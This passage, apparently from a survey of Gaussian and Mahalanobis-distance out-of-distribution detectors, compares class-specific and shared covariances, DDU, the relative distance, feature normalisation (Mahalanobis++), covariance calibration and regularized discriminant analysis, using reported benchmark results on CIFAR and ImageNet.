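The paper's headline gain of 12 points is the AUPR average at the innermost layer. The outermost layer is closest to what later detectors use, and there the gain was small and uneven. For house numbers, separate Gaussians raised the ResNet's AUROC from 90.0% to 93.1% but lowered the DenseNet's from 77.2% to 75.2%. The innermost average also leans heavily on two tests. AUROC rose from 51.1% to 78.1% for house numbers on the DenseNet and from 62.6% to 92.0% for adversarial digits. These two supply 70% of the total AUROC gain at that layer, and the other seven tests average 3.5 points. (The ResNet's figures for the middle and innermost layers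 are identical for both kinds of Gaussian, so the same layer may appear twice.)

The benefit was not always larger in earlier layers. In another experiment, with a network that recognises activities in video, the attacker added a thin frame around each image. Separate Gaussians raised AUROC from 83.2% to 99.4% at the class scores, but only from 91.7% to 92.3% one layer earlier. This is the reverse of what the softmax argument would predict, but the inputs were adversarial, and the result may not hold for OOD ones.

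Reducing the dimensions with PCA can make an unfamiliar image look like the training data, because the image may differ only in the directions that PCA discards. Ndiour and colleagues therefore also measured the reconstruction error, the distance between the original vector and the one reconstructed from its reduced version. At the outermost layer, with CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD data, the reconstruction error alone reached an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 95.0% for the class-specific likelihood and 95.2% for the shared-covariance distance.

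That paper reports gains of up to 13 points, but its shared-covariance baseline used features without PCA, so the gains combine the effects of changing the covariance and reducing the dimensions. The results also vary by dataset. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, again at the outermost layer, AUROC rose from 73.6% to 81.1% on house numbers but fell from 90.6% to 89.4% on LSUN scenes. The researchers chose the number of dimensions using Tiny ImageNet pictures as sample OOD data, which the plain Mahalanobis score does not require.

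### Deep deterministic uncertainty

The best-known detector with class-specific covariances is deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues. Its purpose is to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar but ambiguous ones. DDU works as follows:

1. Train a softmax classifier that has residual connections, and apply spectral normalisation to its weights during training.
2. Pass the training images through the finished network once, and compute the mean, covariance and share of each class.
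3. For a new image, compute the mixture density $\log q(z)$. If it falls below a threshold set from the training data, flag the image as OOD.
4. If the density is high enough, compute the softmax entropy. High entropy marks an ambiguous image, low entropy a clear one.

Both density and entropy are needed, because clear and ambiguous digits have overlapping densities, and the experiment with digits and clothing showed that entropy alone is not enough. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated the practical difference with active learning, in which a program repeatedly selects the images that a person should label next. The pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network trained on images selected for low density reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Selecting for high entropy led to a peak accuracy of about 50%, because it kept choosing ambiguous digits, which have no single correct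 label.

The training step is meant to prevent feature collapse, which no choice of covariance can repair afterwards. Collapse can happen because a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may discard the properties that distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that collapse could explain why earlier density-based detectors needed extra steps such as input perturbation or tuning on OOD data.

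To avoid it, they want a network that keeps distances roughly intact. For any two inputs, the distance between their features should stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves:

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower bound, which they call sensitivity, stops different inputs from merging. The upper bound, smoothness, stops small changes in the input from moving the features far. Residual connections and spectral normalisation work towards both. A residual block outputs $x+g(x)$, its input plus a learned change. Spectral normalisation estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector, and scales the weights down if that factor exceeds a limit. Suppose this keeps $g$ from stretching any difference by more than a factor $\alpha$. Then

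$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\big\|x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\big\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

The left side keeps different inputs apart only if $\alpha$ is below 1. In the digit experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 per layer, which is too loose to guarantee this. They also changed the network's shortcuts to average neighbouring pixels instead of using one pixel in four, as the standard design does. In addition, they let negative activations through at reduced strength. These measures make collapse less likely but don't rule it out, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

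The digit experiment gives the clearest result. Density separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 71.4% for LeNet, 89.0% for VGG-16 and 99.9% for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, while softmax entropy gave about 84% for all three. The ResNet's densities for digits and clothing did not overlap, which rules out feature collapse between those two datasets. The overlap in the other networks is weaker evidence of collapse, since different feature vectors can have the same density.

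### What DDU's results separate

The main experiments used a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, and averaged over 25 training runs. The appendix also gives results without spectral normalisation. Together they yield these AUROC values, in percent, where the last column is the better of two scores from an ensemble of five separately trained networks:

| Training data | OOD data | Entropy, ordinary training | Density, ordinary training | Entropy, spectral norm. | Density, spectral norm. (DDU) | Five networks |
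|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 96.1 | 94.1 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble with a fifth of the computation, and clearly beat it when trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers as OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers again as the OOD data, DDU scored 3.4 points higher than softmax entropy from an ordinarily trained network. About half of that gain came from using density instead of entropy, and the rest came from spectral normalisation. For three other networks, the gain on the same pair of datasets was between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

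The table gives mixed support to the claim that features need regularising first. Density beat entropy without spectral normalisation in four of the five pairs. The exception is CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, where density was 3.4 points worse than entropy until spectral normalisation raised it by 5.0 points. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, gained almost nothing from spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, density scored 89.3% with VGG-16, compared with 85.8% for entropy and 92.8% for an ensemble of VGG networks.

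None of these comparisons swaps the class-specific covariances for a shared one. DDU differs from the detector of Lee and colleagues in its covariance, score and network training, and drops their perturbation and layer ensemble. The appendix isolates the effect of spectral normalisation, but not that of the covariance. DDU's results therefore show that class-specific Gaussians can work well on small images, but not that a shared matrix on the same features would have done worse. Ahuja and colleagues came closer to a direct test and found an advantage of 1.5 points of AUROC at the outermost layer.

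Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur at increasing intensities. They plotted AUROC against intensity for four networks, and DDU outperformed the other single-network methods on all four.

ImageNet was a harder test. The OOD data came from ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned them to ImageNet classes with high confidence. Partly because of that selection, softmax entropy with a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of only 50.7%, no better than guessing. DDU scored 59.4%, the energy score 53.9% and an ensemble of three networks 55.5%. DDU rose to 63.2% with a wider ResNet but scored only 51.7% with VGG-16. It had the highest score with both ResNets, but at an AUROC of 59.4% it still ranks a familiar image as more suspicious than an unfamiliar one about two times in five.

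### A good classifier can be a poor density model

Lee and colleagues drew their shared covariance from the form of a classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues object to using one model both to classify inputs and to judge how familiar they are. They call the problem objective mismatch. For a mixture $q(y,z)$ over labels $y$ and features $z$, the average loss on the training data splits into two parts:

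$$\underbrace{-\log q(y,z)}_{\text{fit to both}}\;=\;\underbrace{-\log q(y\mid z)}_{\text{fit to the labels}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log q(z)}_{\text{fit to the features}} .$$

A softmax layer minimises the first part on the right, an ideal density model would minimise the second, and Gaussian discriminant analysis minimises their sum. At the minimum of the sum, the slopes of the two parts cancel, so unless both slopes are zero, a small change to the model can improve either part while worsening the other. Both parts reach their minimum together when the classes form well-separated clusters, but generally not when classes overlap or labels are wrong.

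A synthetic example has three Gaussian clusters in two dimensions with 4% of the labels wrong. Lower losses are better:

| Fitted to | Loss on labels | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given features (LDA, like a softmax layer) | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Labels and features together (class-specific Gaussians) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Features alone (unlabelled mixture) | – | 4.707 |

The LDA model gave the best label probabilities but spread its Gaussians too widely to describe the data. The class-specific Gaussians described the data almost as well as the unlabelled mixture, but they were overconfident about a point between two classes. The first two rows differ in both their covariances and what they optimise, so the gap between them does not measure the mismatch alone. On CIFAR-10 the effect was mild. Classifying with the Gaussians instead of the softmax layer lowered accuracy from 96.0%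 to 95.9% and raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3% to 4.1%.

This is why DDU keeps the softmax layer for its predictions and uses the Gaussians only for density. This division also strengthens the case for class-specific covariances, because the Gaussians no longer have to produce good label probabilities. Even if a linear layer is the best classifier for a given set of features, and a shared covariance would reproduce it, one can still model the density of those features with a separate covariance for each class. It does not follow that a closer fit to the training features improves detection.

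### The objection from ImageNet

Fitting such a mixture to any trained network is easy. The detector in the pytorch-ood library (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*) computes one mean and covariance per class and uses the likelihood of the full mixture as its score. Its default regularisation constant is $10^{-6}$. But Müller and Hein write that, although Gaussian mixtures have worked in small-scale settings with changes to the training, adapting them to ImageNet as post-hoc detectors "has so far not been successful".

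They included a Gaussian mixture in their own comparison of 44 ImageNet networks. It follows Mukhoti and colleagues in using the log-probability as the score, but divides each feature vector by its length first. Averaged over the networks and five OOD datasets, the results were:

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, normalised features | 56.3% |
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% |
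| Shared covariance, original features | 42.5% |
| Shared covariance, normalised features | 34.9% |

The fair comparison is between the two detectors with normalised features. The one with a shared covariance had the lower average error on all 44 networks, though the mixture did better on three of them when only the near-OOD datasets were counted. The description of the mixture does not specify the form of its covariances or any correction for scarce data, so the result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against class-specific covariances in general.

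Mukhoti and colleagues argue that feature density is reliable only in a suitably regularised network, and Müller and Hein used publicly available networks without modifying them. The mixture's poor results there therefore do not contradict DDU, but they do limit its usefulness, because someone who downloads a finished network usually cannot retrain it. Feature collapse also cannot be the main explanation for those results, because the shared covariance worked far better on the same features.

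Estimation error is a likelier explanation. The gap between the mixture and the normalised shared covariance was smallest, at 6 points, for EVA02-T14, a small vision transformer with 192 features. It was 37.5 points for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, more than the number of training images in any ImageNet class. The pattern is loose, since a DeiT3 transformer with 1,024 features had a gap of under 7 points. If estimation is the main problem, the classes may still differ in spread as much as advocates of separate covariances believe. The remedy would then be a steadier estimate for each class, for instance from a hierarchical model that shares information across classes.

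## The case for keeping the shared covariance and correcting the features or the score

Across the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested, the plain shared-covariance detector's FPR95 ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%. Since the method was the same each time, its success must depend on something about the features. Some researchers therefore keep the shared matrix, which is easy to estimate and takes little compute. They have tried correcting the score, correcting the features, and adjusting the matrix for each new input.

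### Subtracting a Gaussian fitted to all the data

In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance as a remedy for poor detection of near-OOD data. It works as follows:

1. Fit the class means and the shared covariance $\Sigma$ as usual.
2. Fit one more Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring their labels. Call its mean $\mu_0$ and its covariance $\Sigma_0$.
3. For a new input, compute the distance $D_c(z)$ to each class and the distance $D_0(z)$ to the label-free Gaussian.
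4. Subtract the second from the smallest of the first:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c D_c(z)-D_0(z).$$

High values mark an input as unfamiliar. The nearest class stays the same, because $D_0$ does not depend on the class, but the ranking of inputs changes.

The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio. Writing $p_0$ for the density of the label-free Gaussian,

$$\log p(z\mid c)-\log p_0(z)=-\tfrac12\big(D_c(z)-D_0(z)\big)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

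The last term is the same for every input and every class, so the threshold absorbs it. The score therefore measures how much better the best class accounts for the vector than a general description of the training data does. (With class-specific covariances the last term would vary by class, and the distances alone would no longer give the ratio.)

To see why this helps, split the label-free covariance into the spread within classes and the spread between their means:

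$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top .$$

We can rescale the features so that $\Sigma$ has variance 1 in every direction. Along any direction in which all the class means coincide, the spread of the class means adds no variance to the label-free Gaussian. It then has the same mean and variance as the class Gaussians, and their contributions to the score cancel exactly. Since $C$ class means differ from their average in at most $C-1$ directions, only those directions affect the relative distance. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, that is at most 9 of the 512 directions.

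Ren and colleagues illustrated the benefit with simulated vectors of 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, the OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3, and every other mean was zero. An OOD input lies about eight standard deviations from the nearest class in the first feature, which adds about 64 to its distance. But the other features add about 1,023, give or take 45, to every input's distance. This random variation makes the difference harder to detect, and the plain distance had an AUROC of 83.13%. In the relative distance those 1,023 terms cancel, leaving values near zero for familiar inputs and around 56 for OOD ones, and AUROC rose to 100%.

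Real features behaved similarly in the test of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the directions of lower variance had obscured the difference. The relative distance raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. Keeping only the 76 directions of greatest variance gave 79.72%, but 76 was the best of all the numbers tried, whereas the relative distance has nothing to tune. The label-free distance on its own was barely better than chance, at 52.88%.

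### Where the relative distance helps

The 2021 paper covered images, short user requests and DNA. In the DNA task, the network classified sequences of 250 letters into ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences came from 60 other classes. The AUROC values include these:

| Network | Test | Plain distance | Relative distance | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
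| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Trained from scratch | DNA | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Pretrained only | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| Pretrained only | User requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | User requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
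| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | DNA | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

The gains were largest for pretrained networks that had never learned the classes in question. Their features describe much that is irrelevant to those classes, and the subtraction removes much of it. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly better on the user requests and, with the vision transformer in the table, on the images. With BiT, another pretrained image network, the relative distance stayed ahead by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 points on the reverse test. Ren and colleagues suggest that where the advantage shrank or disappeared, fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features.

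DNA was the clearest exception. For the network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% after 50,000 steps to 53.10% after 500,000, even though classification accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off, but on the fine-tuned network it only matched the softmax probability, which needs no Gaussians.

Later work on ImageNet shows the same dependence on fine-tuning. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found the largest gains for pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across twelve networks that had learned the ImageNet classes, the plain and relative distances had the same average FPR95, 37.2%.

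The cancellation can also discard useful evidence. An unfamiliar image may stand out in the directions that do not separate the known classes, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers, and the relative distance ignores those directions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at most 999 directions can survive the subtraction. In Müller and Hein's results, switching a ResNet-50 from the plain to the relative distance lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 61.2%. Most other networks worsened far less on far-OOD data, and several improved.

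### Why Gaussian vectors should have nearly equal lengths

Müller and Hein locate the fault in the features themselves, and specifically in their lengths. Suppose that the vectors of a class really are Gaussian, with variances $\lambda_i$ along the axes of the covariance and a mean with coordinates $\mu_i$ along the same axes. Their squared length then has

$$\text{mean}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2),\qquad \text{variance}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i).$$

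Both sums grow with the number of features, but the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows more slowly than the mean. With 1,024 features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. The length itself is then about 32, and 95% of vectors fall between 30.6 and 33.4. Chance deviations in so many directions nearly average out. (The lengths vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance.)

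To check this on a real network, Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from Gaussians with SwinV2-B's class means and shared covariance, then compared their lengths with those of the actual training features. The artificial lengths barely varied within a class, while the real lengths varied widely within and between classes and had a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning extreme lengths were far more common than under a Gaussian. The features also had heavy tails along individual directions after the class means were subtracted.

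These lengths affected the detector's score. On SwinV2-B, distances tended to increase with vector length, whether or not the inputs were familiar. Müller and Hein then multiplied only the OOD images' vectors by a constant. At twice the original length, the detector caught every OOD image. At about half the original length, it accepted all of them as familiar, and it continued to do so down to a length of zero, where the vector contains no information about the image.

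For example, suppose two equally common classes have feature vectors that point in different directions. Class A has mean (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 along its own direction and 0.2 across it. Class B has mean (0, 20), with standard deviations of 5 along and 1 across. The two classes are equally compact relative to the length of their mean vectors. The shared covariance has variance 1 on the first axis and 12.52 on the second, and most of the second variance comes from B. An OOD input at (3, 3) points 45 degrees away from both classes. Its squared distance to A is $1+9/12.52$, or 1.72, which is below the chi-square threshold of 5.99, so the detector accepts it. An input at (15, 15) has the same direction but a squared distance of 139, so the detector rejects it.

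### Dividing by the length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to replace every vector by

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

before doing anything else. The class means and the shared covariance come from the normalised training vectors, and each new input goes through the same division. In the example, (3, 3) and (15, 15) become the same point, at a distance of several hundred from either class, because the members of each class now differ from one another only by small angles.

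Researchers had previously normalised features mainly for nearest-neighbour detectors and for networks that already use normalised vectors during training. Müller and Hein applied this to ordinary trained networks, whose training gives no particular reason to expect it to help. After normalisation, the features of most networks they examined looked closer to Gaussian, and the class variances became more alike, which suits a shared covariance matrix. The correlation between feature length and score on SwinV2-B also became much weaker.

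The effect was clearest on artificial images such as black squares and noise, which often produce short vectors. There were 17 test sets of such images, and a detector failed a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images in it. The plain detector failed 5 sets on a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a network pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. With normalised features, the detector passed all 17 sets on all three networks.

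For photographs, short vectors can be only part of the explanation. Müller and Hein found that, in several networks, the natural OOD images in NINCO tended to have longer vectors than the ImageNet images. Extra length makes an input easier to detect without normalisation, so dividing by the length can discard useful evidence. Experiments are needed to show whether the better fit outweighs that loss.

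### The test on 44 ImageNet networks

For their 44 networks, Müller and Hein used the five ImageNet OOD datasets listed earlier, two near and three far. Their baselines included a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to nearby training vectors, and ViM, which combines the class scores with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside its main directions. The average FPR95 was:

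| Detector | All five datasets | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Plain distance | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative distance | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Plain distance, normalised features | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative distance, normalised features | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

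Normalising the features lowered the plain detector's error by 7.6 points on average and made it the best of all the detectors on 30 of the 44 networks. It also removed the relative distance's advantage on near-OOD data. The nearest-neighbour detector also uses normalised features but did much worse, so the covariance still helps considerably after normalisation.

NINCO is the cleanest of the five datasets, because its creators checked it for images that belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, normalisation reduced the average error from 53.8% to 42.9%. The error for SwinV2-B, the network with the irregular lengths, fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

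The most extreme case on ImageNet was ResNet50-supcon, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. This network was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes others apart, comparing them by direction. Their lengths are left largely unconstrained, so the failure of a detector sensitive to length is unsurprising. FPR95 also fell sharply for two CIFAR-10 networks trained the same way, from 81.8% to 18.6% and from 78.7% to 17.6%. Without ResNet50-supcon, the average gain on ImageNet would still be about 6.6 points.

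Normalisation lowered the error on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Normalisation raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base model and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one. Both were among the best networks for the plain detector, and Müller and Hein found that these networks' feature lengths already varied little and did not correlate with the score. Normalisation therefore had nothing to correct and only removed information.

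But the recipe does not guarantee such features. Normalisation improved the tiny and small transformers with the same pretraining and recipe by 7.5 and 5.0 points. Another base-size transformer started from the same pretrained weights as the exception but was fine-tuned differently. It classified more accurately, but the lengths of its feature vectors varied strongly, and normalisation lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%. A user therefore cannot tell from a network's architecture or accuracy whether it needs normalisation, but the spread of its training vectors' lengths is a good indication.

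The average error of the third exception, a ResNet-50, rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its error fell by 10.1 points on near-OOD data but rose by 10.8 points on far-OOD data, and the larger ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. Well-behaved lengths cannot be the reason, because the error fell so much on near-OOD data. For these networks, the length may carry real evidence about images very different from the training data.

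### Later tests of normalisation

Two later studies also found that normalisation lowers FPR95, but by different amounts. *MahaVar* tested a ResNet-50 and two transformers on the same five OOD datasets, and normalisation reduced the average FPR95 from 62.86% to 47.42%. It also reduced the average from 66.50% to 49.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.68% to 70.33% on CIFAR-100. Janiak and colleagues measured a drop of only 1.2 points on their twelve transformers, from 37.2% to 36.0%.

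Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of networks. Janiak and colleagues' twelve included no Swin or ConvNeXt networks, many of which had gained ten points or more in Müller and Hein's test. The twelve also included two vision transformers that normalisation made about three points worse, much like the augreg exceptions. The two studies also report different gains for similar networks. For a large DeiT3 transformer with extra pretraining, Müller and Hein report 4.8 points and Janiak and colleagues 2.4. Normalisation helped ten of the twelve networks, so it remains a sensible default, but a gain of seven or eight points is not assured.

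Both studies also tried to improve on it. Janiak and colleagues divide by a power of the length that they choose separately for each network, which lowered the average to 35.3%. *MahaVar* keeps the normalised features and changes the score. A familiar input should be close to one class and far from all the rest, so its distances to the classes should vary a lot, whereas an OOD input may be moderately far from everything. The detector therefore uses

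$$s(z)=\min_c D_c(\hat z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c(\hat z)\big],$$

where the variance is taken over the classes and $\alpha$ sets its weight. This reduced the ImageNet average from 47.42% to 44.74%. The variance is a weak signal alone, with an FPR95 of 88.90%, and the ImageNet weights came from validation images in OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sources. On CIFAR-10 the new score reached 45.56%, but the simple energy score did better, at 39.78%.

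*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shifts the whole distribution of a feature vector's entries to match an in-distribution reference, whereas normalisation fixes only the vector's length. In the paper's comparison, the shift consistently outperformed normalisation for both the plain and the relative distance.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Normalisation leaves the covariance fixed once it has been estimated from the training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* that this is a weakness, because unusual training images inflate the variance in some directions. An OOD input that deviates in one of those directions then appears closer to the training data than it should. They still use one covariance matrix for all classes, but adjust it for each new input.

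Their method starts with normalised features and the shared within-class covariance $\Sigma$. It sets aside the directions in which $\Sigma$ has the least variance, called the residual space. Let $z_r$ be the part of the new input's vector that lies in this space. The detector subtracts the input's own contribution from the covariance,

$$\Sigma_z=\Sigma-z_r z_r^\top,$$

and then measures the distance to the nearest class with $\Sigma_z$ in place of $\Sigma$. Limiting the change to the residual space protects the main directions, which carry most of the information about the classes.

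The reasoning is that a smaller variance in the input's direction should make its deviation count for more. The algebra shows that this is not what usually happens. A standard formula for the inverse of such a matrix gives the new distance as

$$D_c(z)+\frac{\big((z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_r\big)^2}{1-p},\qquad p=z_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_r .$$

If $p$ is below 1, the correction is positive and the distance grows, as intended. But Guo and colleagues found that $p$ is far above 1 on ImageNet features, which makes the correction negative. For example, if $p$ is 101 and the quantity inside the square is 100, a distance of 150 falls to 50. When $p$ is above 1, $\Sigma_z$ is also no longer a valid covariance matrix, because it gives some direction a negative variance. Guo and colleagues prove a condition under which the distance still cannot be negative, and their measurements suggest that this condition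 usually holds.

For large $p$, the formula removes nearly all of the distance that comes from the input's own residual direction. The relative distance has a similar effect, since it also discounts variation that is mostly unrelated to class. Familiar inputs differ from one another in the residual space too, so removing that variation makes their scores more uniform. Guo and colleagues' plots for a CIFAR-100 network show this narrowing. An OOD input can still stand out because all the vectors have length 1. If much of its length lies in the residual space, less remains in the main directions, which keeps it away from the class means.

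The reported improvements over the plain distance are large on CIFAR and uneven on ImageNet. Each row below averages FPR95 over six OOD datasets, and the CIFAR rows also average over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as training data:

| Network | Plain distance | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR | 52.86% | 22.31% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR | 53.61% | 31.73% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.63% | 51.77% |
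| DeiT, ImageNet | 73.86% | 68.29% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 52.07% | 51.89% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 27.11% | 26.94% |
| DINO, ImageNet (trained without labels) | 39.27% | 38.23% |

The calibrated detector also normalises its features, so these gains do not come from calibration alone. The gains are smaller in an ablation that starts from normalised features and adds the method's parts one at a time. On the DenseNet, the complete method lowered FPR95 from 18.86% to 14.63% for CIFAR-10 and from 35.84% to 29.98% for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 33.16% to 26.94% for the ViT and from 60.43% to 51.77% for the ResNet-50.

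Even this starting point differs from Mahalanobis++. It appears to use the covariance of all the data, including the gaps between classes, while the complete method uses the within-class covariance. The ablation has no row for normalised features with the within-class covariance and no calibration, so the calibration's contribution to Müller and Hein's method cannot be isolated. With the covariance of all the data, subtracting the input's contribution made little difference, lowering the error slightly in two of the four tests and raising it slightly in the other two. The clearest evidence for the residual space comes from the ResNet-50, where restricting the change to that space reduced the error from 60.49% to 51.77%. In the other three tests, the restriction reduced the error by less than two points.

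The calibration takes little extra time. Scoring 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 235.59 seconds, compared with 221.53 for the plain distance, and running the network took 218.42 seconds. The program inverts a new matrix for each image, which the formula above would make unnecessary.

Guo and colleagues also combined calibration with the relative distance on near-OOD data, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Calibration lowered FPR95, averaged over four tests, from 73.30% to 62.48% for the plain distance and from 49.96% to 44.93% for the relative distance. On these networks, subtracting the distance to the label-free Gaussian reduced FPR95 more than calibrating the covariance did, and combining the two corrections reduced it further than either alone.

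## The case for partial sharing between classes

A detector can estimate each class's covariance as a weighted average of that class's own matrix and the one shared by all classes. Putting all the weight on the shared matrix gives LDA, and putting it all on the class's own matrix gives QDA. The two-dimensional example from the opening section, with the same threshold of 5.99, shows the effect of intermediate weights.

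| Weight on the shared variance | Variance of A | Variance of B | Distance of (−2, 0) | Distance of (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 4 | 16 (reject) | 4 (accept) |
| 20% | 0.625 | 3.625 | 6.4 (reject) | 4.4 (accept) |
| 50% | 1.19 | 3.06 | 3.4 (accept) | 5.2 (accept) |
| 80% | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.3 (accept) | 6.4 (reject) |
| 100% | 2.125 | 2.125 | 1.9 (accept) | 7.5 (reject) |

When the class-specific variances are mixed with 20% of the shared variance, the detector still gives the same two results as it does with class-specific variances alone. With many feature dimensions, mixing in 20% of the shared covariance matrix would also make every class's matrix invertible, no matter how few examples the class has, as long as the shared matrix is invertible.

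### Friedman's two weights

The idea comes from classification. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, proposed two successive corrections to the covariance of each class. The first moves it towards the shared covariance, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Sigma_c(\lambda)=\frac{(1-\lambda)N_c\Sigma_c+\lambda N\Sigma}{(1-\lambda)N_c+\lambda N}.$$

The second moves the result towards a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

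$$\Sigma_c(\lambda,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_c(\lambda)+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_c(\lambda)}{d}\,I .$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the variances, so the multiple of $I$ has the same average variance as $\Sigma_c(\lambda)$ but the same variance in every direction. Setting both weights to 0 gives QDA, and $\lambda=1$ with $\gamma=0$ gives LDA. When both are 1, the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean in Euclidean distance. With $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, each class is modeled as a spherical Gaussian with its own variance.

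The second correction matters because the sample covariance consistently overestimates the largest variances and underestimates the smallest. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variances, so errors in the narrowest directions dominate it. Suppose a class has estimated variances of 3.99 and 0.01 along two axes. A deviation of 1 along the narrow axis adds 100 to the distance. With $\gamma=0.1$, the variances become 3.79 and 0.21, and the same deviation adds 4.8.

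Friedman tested the method on simulated data with three classes and only 40 training examples in total. He chose the weights by cross-validation, which leaves out one example at a time, classifies it with a model fitted to the rest, and keeps the weights that make the fewest mistakes. With 20 features, the error rates on new data were:

| Class covariances | Class means | Both weights tuned | LDA | QDA |
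|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, round | different | 16% | 26% | 57% |
| Unequal, round | different | 10% | 41% | 60% |
| Equal, elongated | differ mostly in narrow directions | 27% | 24% | 60% |
| Equal, elongated | differ mostly in wide directions | 14% | 24% | 57% |
| Unequal, elongated | identical | 12% | 58% | 44% |
| Unequal, elongated | different | 6% | 28% | 35% |

The tuned method lost in only two cases. It lost by 3 points when LDA's assumptions held exactly and the low-variance directions carried the information, and it did slightly worse than QDA when the covariances were unequal and elongated, with only six features. On real data, 38 wines from three regions with 14 taste scores each, the tuned method's estimated error was 18%, against 26% for LDA and 36% for QDA.

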